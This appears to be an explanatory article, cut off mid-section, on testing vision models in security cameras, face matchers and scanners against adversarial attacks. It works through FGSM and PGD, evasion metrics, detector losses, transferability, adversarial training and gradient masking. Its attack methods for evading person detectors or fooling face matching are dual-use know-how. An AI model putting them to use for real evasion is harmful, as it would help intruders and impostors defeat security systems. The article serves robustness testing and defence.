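# Testing the adversarial robustness of vision models in security products

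## What is being tested when a security product uses a vision model?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when somebody deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Many security products now contain a vision model, which is software that has learned from example images how to interpret new ones. These models pick out people in camera footage, read number plates, compare a face with the photograph on an identity document, search baggage scans for weapons and flag web pages that imitate a bank's login screen. Their robustness matters in practice because somebody stands to gain from a wrong answer in each of these jobs.

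An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known image model, labelled correctly, and computed tiny changes that turned the answer into "ostrich". Across 64 pictures, the changes averaged about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and the altered pictures looked like the originals. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, developed a similar method in security research on detectors of malicious PDF files. The 2017 date is that of the online copy; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US standards institute NIST, credit both groups with independent discoveries in 2013. Goodfellow,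 Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast method for computing such changes, now known as FGSM. The weakness has outlasted the networks of that period, and a 2026 paper on the main family of image networks is titled *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

### Classifiers, detectors and matchers

A classifier puts a whole image into one of a fixed set of categories. A phishing detector can work this way, taking a screenshot of a web page and scoring how likely the page is to be fake. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector that combines several models and passes uncertain cases to human analysts.

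An object detector finds things in an image and returns a box, a label and a score for each. Axis, for example, sells cameras with a built-in detector that recognises humans and vehicles, and the owner can set an alarm for anyone who enters an area, crosses a line or stays too long. Detectors are generally harder to fool than classifiers because they make many overlapping predictions about the same person, at different positions and scales, and an attacker who wants to go undetected has to suppress all of them.

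A matcher compares two images and returns a similarity score. Face verification is the usual case. The product compares a fresh selfie with the photograph on a passport and accepts the person if the score is above a set threshold. The attacker tries to raise the score above that threshold or keep it below.

### From scene to alert

When a security camera films a man climbing a fence into a yard at night, light passes through the lens to the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. The cells cannot tell colours apart, so a colour filter covers them, usually in a repeating block of one red, one blue and two green. A chip called the image signal processor then fills in the missing colours, reduces noise, adjusts tones, and often scales, crops and compresses the picture. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) describes this sequence for the cameras of self-driving vehicles, but none of it is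 specific to cars.

The compressed video then goes to the computer that runs the model. NVIDIA's *Welcome to the DeepStream Documentation*, the manual for a video-analytics toolkit, describes the typical next steps. The software decodes the stream, may straighten a fisheye view or convert the colours, groups frames into batches and runs the model on them. Most models take images of a fixed size, so the software also resizes or crops the frames before the model runs. Preprocessing means everything that happens to an image before it reaches the model.

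The model returns a box around the man with the label "human" and a score, say 0.62. The product compares this score with its operating threshold, the score at which it raises an alert or accepts a match. The man counts as detected at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one path, and the alarm goes off if the path meets a rule such as "inside the yard for more than two seconds".

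Nearly every stage of the product's pipeline can change the outcome of an attack. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) showed that the image signal processor can destroy an adversarial pattern, amplify it or even create one. Earlier attack research had mostly assumed that the camera passes the pattern through intact. The paper's attacks targeted one processor and were designed to spare others feeding the same classifier. They reached a 92% fooling rate against the targeted processor. A tester who feeds image files straight into the model therefore measures only the model's robustness, and the product may be more or less robust.

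Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that hiding a person from a tracking system in one frame may achieve little if the system detects the person again a moment later. Suppose an attack hides the man in 80% of frames, and a camera records 50 frames while he crosses the yard. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing him in all 50 would be 0.8 to the power 50, or about 1 in 70,000. An alarm rule that requires a single detection would catch him almost every time, while one that requires ten in a row would almost never fire. Real frames are not independent, because a pose or distance that hides him in one frame will probably hide him in the next. That is a reason to test on video and count alarms, and recent work has begun to move in that direction. *AdvSerial* (2026) studies pedestrian detectors in roadside cameras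 and traces how sustained frame-by-frame suppression affects the tracker.

### Where the attacker gets in

An attacker can change the scene itself with clothing, a bright light or an adversarial patch (a visible printed pattern). The change has to survive the lens, the sensor and all the preprocessing, at distances and angles the attacker only partly controls.

An uploaded file gives an attacker much finer control than a camera does. Someone who submits a picture to an online identity check can set every pixel, and only the server's resizing and compression change the file before it reaches the model. Phishing pages are similar because the attacker writes the page and the product takes a screenshot of it, without a camera.

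Finally, an attacker can tamper with the data stream. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it, and Kühr and colleagues describe one that injects altered images on the link between the camera and its processor. Such attacks skip the early stages. But an attacker with that much access could also replay an old recording of an empty yard, so a tester should ask why they would use an adversarial example instead.

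### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model is a statement of those three things. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, insist on one because a claim of robustness without it is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, a claim that a camera system resists every attack is false because anyone can cover the camera with a bin bag. Readers also need the threat model to know which results they can compare. *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing success rates when the attackers had different powers or aims.

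*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), for example, assumes an attacker who wants to evade the person detector in a surveillance system. The attacker can wear a patch, which the camera may capture from various angles and distances and anywhere in the frame. The attacker has complete knowledge of one detector while making the patch, but the patch should also work on detectors the attacker has never examined.

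For digital attacks, the "can change" part usually takes the form of a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon): the largest change the attack may make, usually per pixel. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets the attack change each value by at most 8, which is hard to see. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph that a standard classifier labelled "robin" with 98.23% confidence. An attack limited to half that change, ε = 4/255, was enough to make the classifier's answer wrong.

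Carlini and colleagues concede that a per-pixel budget matches real attackers poorly. They defend it as a minimum standard, arguing that a system that fails it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. That inference looks weaker for a product whose attacker can change only the scene, because Phan and colleagues' findings on camera processing suggest that the stages between the scene and the model could remove a change of a few steps per pixel. The budget also fits patches poorly, since a patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount.

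Attackers are grouped by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model and its defences, and can calculate how each pixel affects the score. A grey-box attacker knows the model but not its defences. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. The meaning of grey-box varies. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for any level of knowledge between the other two, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its trained parameters. Anyone comparing two test reports should check which meaning each uses.

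White-box testing is reasonable even when a model sits inside a sealed camera, though the vendor may consider it unfair. Carlini and colleagues justify it with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only what is easy to replace, such as a key. A leaked model can't be replaced as easily as a password. A system that truly withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the converse does not hold.

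### Three numbers from one run

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the system handles correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that it still handles correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate covers only the inputs that the system handles correctly before the attack, and is the share of them that it handles wrongly afterward.

Take 1,000 test images. The product gets 940 right when nobody interferes, and 188 of those stay right under attack.

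- Clean accuracy: 940 / 1,000 = 94%
- Robust accuracy: 188 / 1,000 = 18.8%
- Attack success rate: (940 − 188) / 940 = 752 / 940 = 80%

Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate (0.94 × 0.20 = 0.188). Reporting only one of the three can mislead. Suppose a rival product classifies 500 of the 1,000 images correctly before the attack and still gets 150 of those right under it. Its attack success rate is 70%, which looks better than the first product's 80%. But its robust accuracy is 15%, which is worse than 18.8%, and its clean accuracy is only 50%.

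Definitions of attack success rate also differ. Guo and colleagues divide by all the adversarial examples, whether or not the model classified the original correctly. If the 60 images that the first product originally got wrong stay wrong, its attack success rate becomes 812 / 1,000, or 81.2%. The change in definition makes little difference for a product with high clean accuracy, but it raises the rival's rate from 70% to 85%.

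And 188 is only the number of images that survived this particular attack. A stronger one might leave fewer.

### Which way it fails

All three numbers treat every error alike, but a security tester needs to distinguish missed intruders from false alarms. Suppose two cameras are each tested under attack on 500 scenes with an intruder and 500 without. The first misses 100 intruders and raises no false alarms, while the second catches all 500 intruders and raises 100 false alarms. A guard would not consider the cameras equivalent, but both classify 900 of the 1,000 scenes correctly, so they have the same robust accuracy of 90%.

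Carlini and colleagues give malware detection as a case where defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. In surveillance, attackers can also exploit false alarms. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe attacks that flood a system with ghost detections or distract its operators. A guard who has seen forty false alarms in an evening may well ignore the next one. For detectors, Guo and colleagues list separate measures, including the share of real objects that disappear from the detector's output and the increase in false detections.

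Which error is more dangerous in a face matcher depends on how the product uses it. At a login screen, a false match is worse because it lets an impostor in, while a failed match only annoys a legitimate customer. When a camera searches for banned visitors, a failed match is worse because it lets the banned person walk past. A test report that gives a single "face matching robustness" figure doesn't show how well the matcher resists the error that matters to the buyer.

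The operating threshold sets the balance between missed detections and false alarms. With a lower threshold, the yard camera misses fewer intruders but raises more false alarms. Biggio and colleagues observed that an input that only just crosses the threshold stops working when the defender shifts it slightly, so a sensible attacker pushes the score as far past the threshold as possible. Testers therefore benefit from recording the scores as well as the pass or fail results.

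### Bad weather is a different test

Vendors already know that cameras make mistakes. The Axis manual warns that fog, direct light, poor light and a noisy image can delay or prevent detections. It also lists causes of false alarms, including insects on the lens, headlights in heavy rain, human-size animals, and a small van emerging from behind a wall, which can look tall and narrow like a person. Testing for such conditions means collecting or simulating them and counting the errors, which gives an average error rate over conditions that occur naturally.

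An attacker deliberately searches for inputs that make a system fail, including rare ones that random testing would probably miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

Szegedy and colleagues compared deliberate changes with random noise on images of handwritten digits. Deliberate changes averaging about 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made one small network misclassify every digit. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 4.3% error rate. In another demonstration, accuracy was still 51% with noise of size 1, which left the digits barely readable to a person.

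Good results against noise and rain are weak evidence that a product will withstand an attacker. Likewise, a camera that passes an adversarial test with a small perturbation limit, such as 8/255, may still fail to detect a person in fog, because fog can change pixel values by far more than that.

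## How do FGSM and PGD generate attacks?

FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) and PGD (projected gradient descent) are the two standard ways to compute an adversarial example when the tester has access to the model's internals. Both calculate how each pixel affects the model's error, then change the pixels to increase that error. FGSM does this once, while PGD repeats it in small steps, which takes longer but usually fools the model on more images.

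### Loss and gradient

The loss measures how wrong a model's answer is. For a classifier it is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 if p is 90% and 2.30 if p is 10%.

The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each input changes. If a pixel's entry is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. If the entry is −3, darkening the pixel raises the loss. Training software already computes gradients because it uses them to adjust the model's weights (its internal numbers) and lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

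FGSM does so with one formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function reduces each gradient entry to its sign, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full budget ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the FGSM formula by treating the loss as linear near the original image. If gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel value i and δᵢ the change to that value, the loss rises by about Σ gᵢδᵢ. No change may be larger than ε, so the sum is greatest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ.

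### A detector with four pixels

A toy person detector takes four grey pixels as input. It multiplies each pixel's value by a weight, adds the results and a bias of −0.40, and reports a person if the total is above zero.

| Pixel | Weight | Original | Change | After FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.03 | 0.57 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.40 | +0.03 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.50 | −0.03 | 0.47 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.70 | +0.03 | 0.73 |

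The original score is 0.30 − 0.12 + 0.40 − 0.14 − 0.40 = 0.04, so the detector reports a person. The loss rises as this score falls, so the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the ones with negative weights. With ε = 0.03, the score falls by 0.03 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.2) = 0.03 × 1.8 = 0.054. The new score is −0.014, so the detector no longer reports a person.

Random changes of the same size would probably have failed, because only two of the 16 ways to add or subtract 0.03 at each of four pixels lower the score below zero.

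FGSM is exact for a linear model like this one, so no other attack within the budget lowers the score further. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, a large budget that still left the digits readable.

### Why more pixels help the attacker

If a linear detector takes n pixel values and its weights have an average magnitude of m, FGSM shifts its score by ε × m × n, where ε is the limit on the change to each pixel value. That limit doesn't depend on image size, but the small changes all push the score in the same direction, so their total effect grows with the number of pixels.

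A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average size of the weights is 0.001, a budget of 8/255 can shift the score by about 4.7. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are the same size, a typical random shift is ε × m × √n, which is about 0.012 here, or 388 times smaller. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues' digit network withstood random noise larger than the changes that fooled it.

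The weights might get smaller as images get larger. If they shrink in inverse proportion to n, the attacker's total shift stops growing. But the effect of random noise then shrinks, so the attacker's advantage over noise keeps growing.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are close enough to linear for FGSM to work, partly because designers make training easier by choosing components that behave almost linearly. In their best-known demonstration, changing each pixel value by 0.007 made GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, change its answer.

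### PGD step by step

FGSM measures the slope at the original image and assumes that it holds across the whole budget. In a real network the slope changes along the way. PGD therefore takes a small step, measures the slope again and takes another:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ)) )

The step size is α, and Π stands for projection, which means pulling the image back inside the budget. A full attack runs like this:

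1. Start from a random image within ε of the original at every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: if a value is now more than ε from the original, set it to the nearest allowed value.
5. Clip: if a value is below 0 or above 1, set it to 0 or 1, because no image file can hold it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.
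7. Restart from a new random image and count the model as fooled if any of the runs succeeds.

For example, a pixel might have an original value of 0.50, with a budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.01. If the attack starts the pixel at 0.512, the next two steps take it to 0.522 and then 0.532. The second value is outside the budget, so projection brings it back to 0.530. A pixel with an original value of 0.99 could reach 1.02 under the budget alone, but clipping limits it to 1.00.

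Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The network they had trained to resist attacks classified 87.3% of unattacked test images correctly. With ε = 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The test set has 10,000 images, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the number of robust images by about 1,030.

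### Choosing the settings

A PGD result means little without its four settings.

A larger perturbation budget, ε, lets the attacker change each pixel more. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks hardened with ten-step PGD kept 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255. A tester can plot accuracy at several budgets, which is more informative than a single result.

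**Step size.** The attack may never reach the edge of the budget if its steps are too small, and it can keep jumping over the best point if they are too large. A random start can be as much as 2ε from where a pixel needs to go, so the step size times the number of steps should be at least 2ε. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero, 2026) used ten steps of ε/4, for a total of 2.5ε.

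Increasing the number of PGD steps from 7 to 20 lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 50.0% to 45.8%. The loss usually rises fast and then levels off, so a tester should keep adding steps until the accuracy stops falling.

Restarting an attack can find errors that a single run misses. On handwritten digits, the same researchers' hardened network kept 93.2% accuracy against one run of 40 steps, 90.4% against twenty runs of 40 steps, and 89.3% against twenty runs of 100 steps. The last attack needed 2,000 gradient calculations per image, compared with 40 for the first.

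Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD misses adversarial images with much higher loss by running it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at different adversarial images with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence covers only the networks they tried, and PGD can still fail on a model whose gradients are useless or misleading (gradient masking).

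### Targets and norms

The attacks so far have been untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the answer, for example "harmless" for a bag that contains a knife. FGSM then uses the loss for the chosen label and moves downhill:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, chosen label))

Targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal when a model has only two labels, such as "phishing" and "safe", but very different goals when it has a thousand. With that many labels, an untargeted attack might only change the label from one dog breed to another, which inflates the success rate without harming anyone.

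The budget also depends on the norm used to measure the change. The per-pixel limit uses the L∞ norm. The L2 norm measures the overall length of the change, √(Σ δᵢ²), so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. For L2 attacks, FGSM and PGD follow the gradient itself instead of its signs, and projection shrinks the whole change until its length fits the budget.

In the four-pixel example, the FGSM change has an L2 length of 0.06. An L2 attack of the same length lowers the score by 0.061, compared with 0.054 for FGSM. It does so by changing the third pixel, which has the largest weight, by 0.048 and the fourth by only 0.012.

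L2 budgets depend heavily on image size. A change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 norm of 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 on a 224 × 224 image, so "L2 = 0.5" can't be interpreted unless the report also gives the resolution.

The ε set in attack software does not always limit the total change to an image. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, found one attack that applies ε to each step instead of the total, and another that produced changes of 7 when set to ε = 5 on the 0–255 scale. They also found that L∞ was a poor guide to how visible a change is. The attack with the smallest L∞ change in their comparison was more visible than one with a larger L∞ change, both by eye and on a measure designed to match human judgement. L2 tracked that measure better. Measuring the finished images is therefore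 more reliable than trusting the software setting.

### What changes for detectors

A classifier gives one answer per image, so its loss has one part. A detector's loss typically has three:

L = L_class + L_box + L_objectness

The class part measures wrong labels and the box part measures misplaced boxes. The objectness part measures whether the detector is right about there being an object at each candidate position. (Some detectors fold objectness into the class scores.)

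An intruder who wants to avoid detection would attack the objectness part of the loss, which for a real object is −ln(o), where o is the detector's objectness score. Lowering the score of a man in a yard from 0.62 to 0.30 raises this term from 0.48 to 1.20. An attacker who wants false alarms raises the objectness score where there is no object. The class part matters too, because a camera that raises alerts only for humans won't raise one for a man it labels as a dog. An attacker could also use the box part to shift a detection out of the alarm zone.

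A tester who maximises the total loss may get a dramatic result from the wrong kind of failure, because the loss can rise when the detector falsely detects ten extra people while still detecting the real one.

The usual score for detectors, mean average precision (mAP), has the same weakness. It combines missed objects, false detections and wrong labels into one percentage, so it doesn't give the share of people a detector missed. In the benchmark, a box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box well enough. Winter and colleagues show how much mAP depends on the attack's goal. TOG, an older family of gradient attacks, cut a YOLOv3 detector's mAP from 78.7% to 17.2% when used to make objects vanish, to 37.1% when used to add fake ones, and to 1.9% when the goal was any error.

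### What changes for face matchers

A face matcher has no fixed list of labels. It turns each face into an embedding, which is a list of typically a few hundred numbers, and compares two embeddings. A common comparison is cosine similarity:

s(x, r) = f(x) · f(r) / ( ‖f(x)‖ ‖f(r)‖ )

Here x is the selfie, r is the reference photograph and f is the network that produces the embeddings. The similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction.

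To raise the similarity score s, an impostor uses FGSM to add ε · sign(∇ₓs) to the selfie x. A person avoiding recognition subtracts this term instead. If the product accepts a match at 0.40 and the impostor starts at 0.15, the attack must raise the score by at least 0.25, plus a margin in case the server's compression reverses some of the increase.

If an evasion test uses the reference photograph itself as the selfie, the similarity is already at its maximum, so the gradient is zero. FGSM then has no direction in which to change the image, and the matcher wrongly appears perfectly robust. PGD's random start avoids this problem, but using two different photographs of the person is more realistic.

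### Do attacks carry over between detectors?

Attackers often have to build an attack on one model and use it on another. Winter and colleagues tested how well this works with seven detectors, all trained on one public image collection (COCO) and tested on another (VOC2007). They used four recent attacks that change the whole image slightly, and left out printed patches. They included no attack designed to make objects vanish, because no recent attack of that kind had public code. This is a serious gap for anyone testing a security camera, although some of the attacks they used also cause missed objects.

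The strongest attack, OSFD, distorts a network's intermediate features. The table shows how much of each detector's original mAP OSFD removed, depending on which detector the attacker used to build it.

| Detector under attack | Built on YOLOv3 | Built on Faster R-CNN | Built on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (convolutional) | 91.3% (same model) | 70.4% | 67.3% |
| Faster R-CNN (convolutional) | 90.7% | 95.7% (same model) | 89.8% |
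| FCOS (convolutional) | 92.6% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| YOLOX (convolutional) | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| DETR (convolutional and transformer) | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| Mask R-CNN (transformer backbone) | 85.5% | 77.6% | 99.4% (same model) |
| DINO (transformer) | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, while transformers compare its parts with one another. In tests by Winter and colleagues, attacks built on convolutional detectors removed about 90% of DETR's mAP and around 80% of Mask R-CNN's, even though both contain transformers. Only DINO resisted the attacks, so the results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that current attacks carry over poorly to transformer-based detectors.

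DINO was also the most accurate of the seven, so its resistance may come from its size or training rather than its transformer architecture. The benchmark's weaker attacks also suggest this. When built on YOLOv3, EBAD, which tries to make detectors mislabel objects, reduced the mAP of YOLOX, a convolutional detector, by 12.1% and that of Mask R-CNN by 17.1%. None of the four attacks was built on DINO, so the benchmark gives no evidence about how DINO would do against an attacker who had a copy of it.

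Attacks can also fail to transfer between near-identical models. The TOG attack that cut one YOLOv3 implementation to 1.9% mAP lowered another from 75.8% to 59.5%. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust.

### Training a model to resist

The main defence against these attacks is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on handwritten digits. The network's error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2%.

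Mądry and colleagues wrote the idea as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that makes the loss largest for each image x with correct label y. The outer part is the training, which chooses weights θ that keep even this worst loss small. In practice, the developers run PGD on each batch and then update the weights using the attacked images. Seven PGD steps add seven gradient calculations per update, so training takes roughly eight times as long.

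FGSM is a faster way to do the inner part, but a network trained with it can learn to resist only FGSM's particular changes. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained this way had no resistance to PGD. Adding random noise to FGSM helps at smaller budgets. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, one such method was tested on CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. At 8/255, it nearly matched PGD training, with 22.7% robust accuracy against 23.8%. At 32/255, it dropped to 0%, while PGD training kept 4.1%.

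RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their robustness to attack. It tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lists a lower robust accuracy where another attack has done better. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ordinary network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. A network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method is listed at 87.14% and 44.04%. The leader, from 2024, reaches 93.68% and 73.71%, with a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. Even this model misclassifies about a quarter of the dataset's tiny photographs when an attacker makes changes that are hard to see. On CIFAR-100, the leader is listed at 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

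These figures are for bare models. In *RobustBench*, the project's documentation, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that they generally reject models that use randomness or have no useful gradients, because such features often block gradient attacks without making a model much more robust. A security product that randomly crops its frames before classifying them would not qualify.

### What robustness costs

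In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with models trained normally. The best normal CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.5% clean accuracy, nearly six points above the top robust model on the leaderboard. The leaderboard itself shows a gap of only 1.1 points because the ordinary network it uses for comparison is far from the best available.

A fairer comparison uses the same network design with and without adversarial training. Where Bunzel could match designs exactly, adversarial training lowered accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes, the average drop was 8.5 points at 4/255. These gaps are approximate because the accuracies came from different papers and training recipes. In a product that checks thousands of bags or faces a day, an eight-point drop would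 still cause many extra mistakes.

Adversarial training can make a model less accurate in fog. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model got 74.4% right, while the three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helps on average across the kinds of image damage in that test set, but the owner of an outdoor camera should test fog separately before paying for an adversarially trained model.

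Detectors seem to get a better deal. Winter and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 on attacked images and measured its mAP:

| Images used for retraining | Unattacked | Under OSFD | Under strong EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Unattacked images | 75.8% | 8.3% | 28.1% |
| OSFD images | 73.5% | 69.1% | 53.5% |
| Strong EBAD images | 68.7% | 49.4% | 66.0% |
| 75% OSFD, 25% strong EBAD | 73.0% | 68.9% | 64.8% |

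Training on a mix of two attacks with different effects worked best overall, and it lowered mAP on unattacked images by less than three points. Adding unattacked images to the training set greatly reduced robustness and improved accuracy very little.

These results look almost too good compared with RobustBench, probably because of how the attack images were made. The tables list the detector used for each attack, such as YOLOv3, but not whether the researchers remade the attacks after retraining. Retraining on ordinary images raised mAP under a weaker version of EBAD from 22.0% to 48.7%. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the detector getting used to the test collection, but we would also expect this gain if the attack images were fitted to the old weights and not the new ones.

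Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network kept 86.0% accuracy against seven-step PGD images built on an ordinary copy of the network, but only 50.0% against images built on the hardened network itself. Anyone testing a vendor's "hardened" detector should therefore build the attack on the hardened version.

### What FGSM is still good for

FGSM needs one gradient calculation per image, so a tester can run it on thousands of images in minutes. It is a good first check that the attack code works and a quick way to spot a sudden change after a model update. If FGSM succeeds, that is enough to show that the model isn't robust, without testing a stronger attack. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, for example, FGSM reduced an ordinary digit classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

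Withstanding FGSM does not prove that a model is robust, and ranking models by their FGSM results can also mislead. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero compared four small medical-image models, and the one that ranked first under FGSM ranked second under PGD.

Mądry and colleagues give a more extreme case, an earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can be 70% accurate against that attack.

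## How do you know the attack was strong enough?

Suppose a tester runs PGD on a baggage classifier, and the classifier still gets 70% of the images right. That result alone doesn't show whether the classifier resists small changes or PGD missed changes that would have fooled it. An attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack within the same budget might lower the figure.

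One successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but when an attack fails, others may still work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) make this point in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, after breaking most of a set of defences whose designers had reported good results. Mathematical proofs can sometimes settle the question, but Carlini and colleagues note that these proofs often work only for networks designed with a proof in mind, and only for the particular images examined. Most testers therefore have to rely on attacks and look for signs that an attack went wrong.

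### Gradient masking

A model's gradients are masked when adversarial examples exist but an attack that follows the gradients doesn't find them. Some developers mask gradients on purpose, as a defence, and others by accident. Masked gradients may be shattered, random or vanishing.

Shattered gradients come from processing steps whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly. Suppose a product rounds every pixel value to the nearest eighth before the model receives the image. A pixel at 0.60 becomes 0.625, and so do pixels at 0.59 and 0.61. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. But an attacker with a budget of 0.05 could darken it to 0.55, which rounds to 0.50. The model would then receive a change of 0.125, two and a half times the budget, so rounding makes this pixel easier to attack even though PGD fails.

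Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, has jumps like these. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Its designers built an attack for this encoding and measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues used a better attack and reduced accuracy to 0%.

Random gradients come from defences that behave differently each time they run. For example, a network might switch at random between two equally likely settings, where the gradient for one pixel is +3 in one setting and −1 in the other. Brightening the pixel raises the loss on average, but PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. If it samples one setting per step, it brightens the pixel half the time and darkens it the other half, so it makes no progress on average. Stochastic activation pruning, which switches off randomly chosen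 parts of a network, causes this problem. Its original evaluation used a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step and cut the defence's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031.

Vanishing gradients come from long calculations. To find a gradient, software multiplies the slopes of all the stages between the pixels and the loss. With 50 stages and a slope of 0.1 at each, the product is 10⁻⁵⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. PixelDefend uses a generative model to redraw each image before classifying it, which makes the calculation very long. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 9%.

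A gradient can also vanish because a classifier is too confident. Suppose its raw scores are 300 for "knife" and 100 for "harmless". The probability of "harmless" is then about e⁻²⁰⁰, which the computer stores as zero, so the gradient of the usual loss is zero too. Dividing all the scores by 100 brings the gradient back without changing the classifier's answer. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network with this problem. Its clean accuracy was 81.3%, and a 100-step attack using the usual loss lowered it only to 79.7%, which looks like near-perfect robustness. Attacks that avoided the problem lowered it to 40.2%.

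### Checks that expose a weak attack

Some attacks should always do at least as well as others. When they don't, something is wrong with the attack or the gradients. Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. both base their checks on this idea.

The first check is to vary the budget, ε, which limits how much the attack can change the image. An attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a man in a yard with a picture of the empty yard, so the success rate should reach 100% when the budget is large enough. If it levels off at 90%, the attack is failing to find changes that exist. The success rate also shouldn't fall as ε grows, because every change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one.

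PGD should beat FGSM, since it can start with a similar step and then improve on it. If FGSM fools more images, PGD is probably stuck or has the wrong step size. Plotting the loss at each step for a single image helps. The loss should mostly rise, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

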